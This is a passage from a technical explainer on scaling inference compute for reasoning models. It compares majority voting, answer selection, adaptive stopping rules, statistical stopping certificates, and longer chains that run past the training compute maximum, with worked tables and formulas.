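These results seem to contradict Sharma and Chopra, who found that sequential refinement usually beat parallel voting at equal token budgets. The difference may come partly from which answer the system returns. Snell and colleagues found that their revision model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so they chose an answer from the whole sequence instead of taking the last. They also trained the model to revise, because prompting an ordinary model to do so was ineffective.

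Mirzaei's models were small, and a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off some chains before they reached an answer. The limit hurts methods that rely on one final chain more than voting, which can still produce an answer when a few chains are unfinished. Letting the 7-billion-parameter model pick among eight chains lost to the vote by 2.4 points overall, but beat it by 2.7 points on the 109 problems that every method finished. So picking and voting are close to tied at this size.

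### More samples or more checking

Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its chains, and a selector reads the whole pool and picks a correct chain 60% of the time if there is one. The budget is 32 units. One chain costs one unit, and so does one selection. The system returns the answer that most selections favour. If the selections are independent and the mistaken ones all agree, the results are as follows:

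| Chains | Selections | Pool contains a correct chain | System returns a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1 | 96% | 58% |
| 25 | 7 | 93% | 66% |
| 21 | 11 | 89% | 67% |
| 17 | 15 | 83% | 66% |
| 7 | 25 | 52% | 44% |

The best split between chains and selections is in the middle of the range, and accuracy changes little on either side of it. Real selectors tend to repeat their mistakes, and if all the selections were identical, one would be enough. Extra selections therefore help less than they would if their errors were independent, and the best split would have more chains.

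Toshniwal and colleagues ran a version of this test on their 256 AIME and HMMT problems. One system drew $2N$ chains and took a vote among their answers. The other drew $N$ chains, ran GenSelect on them $N$ times, and took a vote among the selected answers.

| Model and use of the budget | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, all chains | 82.8% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, half on selection | 82.4% | 85.9% | 87.1% |
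| QwQ-32B, all chains | 66.4% | 66.8% | 68.0% |
| QwQ-32B, half on selection | 69.5% | 69.5% | 71.9% |

At $N = 4$, DeepSeek-R1 solved one more problem when the whole budget went to chains than when part of it went to selection. At $N = 16$, it solved seven more with selection. The vote had stopped improving by 16 chains, so doubling to 32 added nothing, whereas selection could still recover correct answers that the vote had missed. QwQ-32B gained from selection at every size, because its votes missed more of the correct answers among its chains, which left more for a selector to find even in a small pool.

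Counting a selection as equal to one chain is an approximation, since the two can differ in length. Selection also takes longer, because it can't begin until the chains have finished. In Mirzaei's tests, a model that picked among eight of its own chains used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens per output token, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for plain sampling. If a provider charges for input, voting is an even better value than selection.

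With few chains and a strong model, checking answers can use more compute than voting and still be less accurate. Komiyama and colleagues compared ways of choosing among five GPT-OSS-20B answers on AIME 2025. Voting scored 85.4%, a tournament between the answers scored 82.9%, and three trained scorers each scored about 80%. Choosing a correct answer whenever one was among the five would have scored 91.0%.

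Chains that share one processor also compete for time, as in the AIMO contest, where gpt-oss-20b scored lower with 32 chains than with eight.

### Stopping when the vote is settled

A fixed number of chains wastes compute on easy problems. An adaptive system draws chains one at a time, or in small batches, and stops when the leading answer looks safe. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced one such method, Adaptive-Consistency. After each chain, the system does the following:

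1. It counts the votes for the leading answer, $n_1$, and for the runner-up, $n_2$.
2. It estimates the chance that the runner-up is really the more common of the two.
3. If that chance is below a threshold, or if the system has reached its maximum number of chains, it stops and returns the leader. Otherwise it draws another chain.

The estimate in step 2 treats every possible split between the two answers as equally likely before any votes arrive. It then comes to

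$$\int_0^{1/2} \frac{x^{n_1}(1-x)^{n_2}}{B(n_1+1,\,n_2+1)}\,dx$$

where $x$ is the leader's share of the votes that go to either answer and $B$ is the beta constant from earlier, not the budget. Take a threshold of 5% and two problems. On an easy one, every chain gives the same answer. The other is the counting problem from the first section, with its eight chains in their original order.

| Chains drawn | Easy problem, votes | Chance the runner-up is ahead | Counting problem, votes | Chance the runner-up is ahead |
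|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–0 | 25% | 1–0 | 25% |
| 2 | 2–0 | 13% | 1–1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3–0 | 6% | 2–1 | 31% |
| 4 | 4–0 | 3%, so it stops | 2–1 | 31% |
| 5 | | | 2–2 | 50% |
| 6 | | | 3–2 | 34% |
| 7 | | | 3–3 | 50% |
| 8 | | | 4–3 | 36%, so it continues |

If the model's true rates of answering the counting problem are 50% for 233 and 37.5% for 200, the expected lead becomes large enough to stop sampling only after about 150 chains, although chance can end sampling much sooner. Either way, the system will probably return 233, which is wrong.

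*Let's Sample Step by Step* reports that, across 17 datasets and three models, the method used two to four times fewer samples than voting over a fixed number and lost less than 0.1% accuracy on average.

Komiyama and colleagues use a similar rule that also allows for answers the model has not yet given. It multiplies the odds that the leading answer is truly the most common one by the number of different answers seen so far, and stops sampling when the result passes a threshold. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of three chains matched the accuracy of a fixed vote of ten, and about ten matched a fixed vote of 100. The rule saved a smaller share of tokens than of chains, because problems where it stops early also tend to have short chains.

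### Sharing a budget across many problems

If a system has many problems and one total budget, it can give each new chain to the problem that needs it most. Feng and colleagues worked out the ideal allocation for a system that knows every problem's margin $m$ (the measure of how far the most common answer is ahead) in advance:

$$x_m = \frac{\ln(m/\lambda)}{m} \quad\text{if } m \ge \lambda, \qquad x_m = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

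The total budget sets the cut-off, $\lambda$. With a cut-off of 0.01, a problem with a margin of 0.5 gets eight chains, one with 0.1 gets 23, and one with 0.03 gets 37. A problem with a margin of 0.015 gets 27, and one below 0.01 gets none, because the same chains would help more on other problems. For the typical spread of margins, this allocation makes the error fall in inverse proportion to the average number of chains instead of its square root, so halving the error takes twice as many chains rather than four times.

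In practice, the margins are unknown beforehand. The paper's method, Blend-ASC, estimates confidence as the votes come in and gives the next chain to the problem with the lowest confidence. It relies mainly on Adaptive-Consistency's estimate at first, but as it uses up the budget, it shifts to a stricter measure that works better with large samples.

At temperature 0.8, Blend-ASC needed an average of 6 to 14 chains per question on GSM8K and MATH to match the accuracy of a plain vote over 64 chains. Across all the team's tests at that temperature, including science questions, it needed 6.8 times fewer chains than the plain vote. At temperature 1.0, where answers vary more, it needed three to four times fewer.

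These figures cover only questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. On a full benchmark, an adaptive method would also spend chains on problems where the vote is close and the most common answer is wrong, and settling those votes faster does not raise accuracy. The tests also drew votes from 100 stored answers per question instead of generating new ones.

Adaptive methods use less compute but take longer, because the system must wait for some chains to finish before deciding whether to draw more. Drawing chains in batches is a compromise, and so is the AIMO system's rule of cancelling the remaining chains once four give the same answer.

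### What a stopping certificate covers

A stopping rule that checks after every chain has many chances to stop on a fluke. If a model gives only two answers, each equally often, its first four chains agree one time in eight, and Adaptive-Consistency with a 5% threshold would stop there. The threshold therefore does not limit how often the method returns an answer other than the model's most common one.

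Several newer methods do set such a limit. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) gives a stopping rule under which the returned answer differs from the model's most common one with probability at most $\varepsilon$, however long the sampling continues. The guarantee requires independent chains and no tie for the most common answer.

These rules work like a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of the money on answer $r$ against answer $a$ before each chain. After $N_r$ chains ending in $r$ and $N_a$ ending in $a$, the gambler has

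$$(1+\lambda)^{N_r}(1-\lambda)^{N_a}$$

If $a$ is at least as common as $r$, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in 20. Reaching 20 units is therefore evidence at the 5% level that $r$ is more common, no matter when the gambler stops. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the 4–3 vote on the counting problem leaves 0.98 units, which is no evidence that $r$ is more common. A two-to-one lead reaches 20 units at 36 votes to 18. Adaptive-Consistency would have stopped at around 18 to 9, so the guarantee requires roughly twice as many chains here.

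*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of whether any unseen answer could be more common than the leading one. The method needs no list of possible answers, which suits mathematics, but the user must name the answer to certify before sampling starts. The number of chains needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap in frequency between the top two answers, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

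A simpler guarantee can require too many samples to be useful. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives a rule that, at the 5% level, cannot stop before 53 chains even if all of them agree. The paper limits each question to 20 samples, so the rule never stops early.

These certificates don't show that an answer is correct. With enough chains, a vote on the counting problem would certify 233. For Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, the most common answer was right on 45% of the problems. A system that certified every answer at the 5% level would therefore score at most about 48%.

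*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a scorer's ratings to decide how much to bet on each chain. A bad scorer cannot invalidate the certificate, because the guarantee holds for any betting strategy that uses only past chains. But certification indicates accuracy only if the majority is usually right, which the paper checks by experiment.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that the harder problems in MATH-500 had narrower voting margins. A system could use a narrow margin as a signal to switch to a stronger method, such as a selector or a longer chain, instead of continuing to vote.

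### Runs longer than those in training

How well one long run competes with many samples depends partly on how the model was trained. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay from the research organization Forethought, distinguishes models that stop improving once they reach the most compute they used on a task in training from models that keep improving beyond it. Tillman calls the ability to keep improving compute extrapolation.

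To keep one unusually long training task from distorting the measure, Tillman takes as the training maximum, $N$, the level of compute per task that covers 99% of all training compute. Two numbers then describe a model. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which accuracy stops rising. The slope, $s$, compares the gains beyond $N$ with those that the earlier curve, $f$, would have predicted:

$$\text{accuracy at compute } C = f(N) + s\,[f(C)-f(N)]$$

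A slope of 1 means that the model improves as fast as before, and a slope of 0 means that it has stopped.

Tillman thinks that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could not do this, and that the labs began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains. Ghosal and colleagues' results fit that view, since their models had learned from R1 and got worse when forced to continue. But outsiders can't see how much compute a lab used per task in training, so they can't easily tell whether a given long run exceeds that amount. The mathematical results that OpenAI published in October 2026 came mostly from single agents working for hours, and those runs may or may not have exceeded it.

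One longer run beats a vote only if the slope is large enough. DeepSeek-R1-0528 gained 13.2 points from a vote among 16 chains. Suppose each doubling of a chain's length had added five points up to the training maximum. A chain 16 times as long as that maximum is four doublings longer, so it would add 20 points at a slope of 1 and would need a slope of about 0.66 to match the vote. It would also take 16 times as long to run.

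The comparison changes beyond 16 chains, because going from 16 votes to 64 did not improve accuracy. The same extra compute could make each of the 16 chains four times as long. If the model's ceiling is at least four times its training maximum, longer chains would probably do better than more votes, as long as accuracy still rises with length.

Longer chains can also raise the ceiling on voting accuracy, which more votes cannot do. If extra thinking increases the share of chains that reach the correct answer from 30% to 45%, while 40% still reach the same wrong answer, the vote will pick the correct answer given enough votes, where before it would almost certainly have failed. If a model stops improving once its chains reach the maximum length used in training, that improvement has to come from checking the samples or using a better model.
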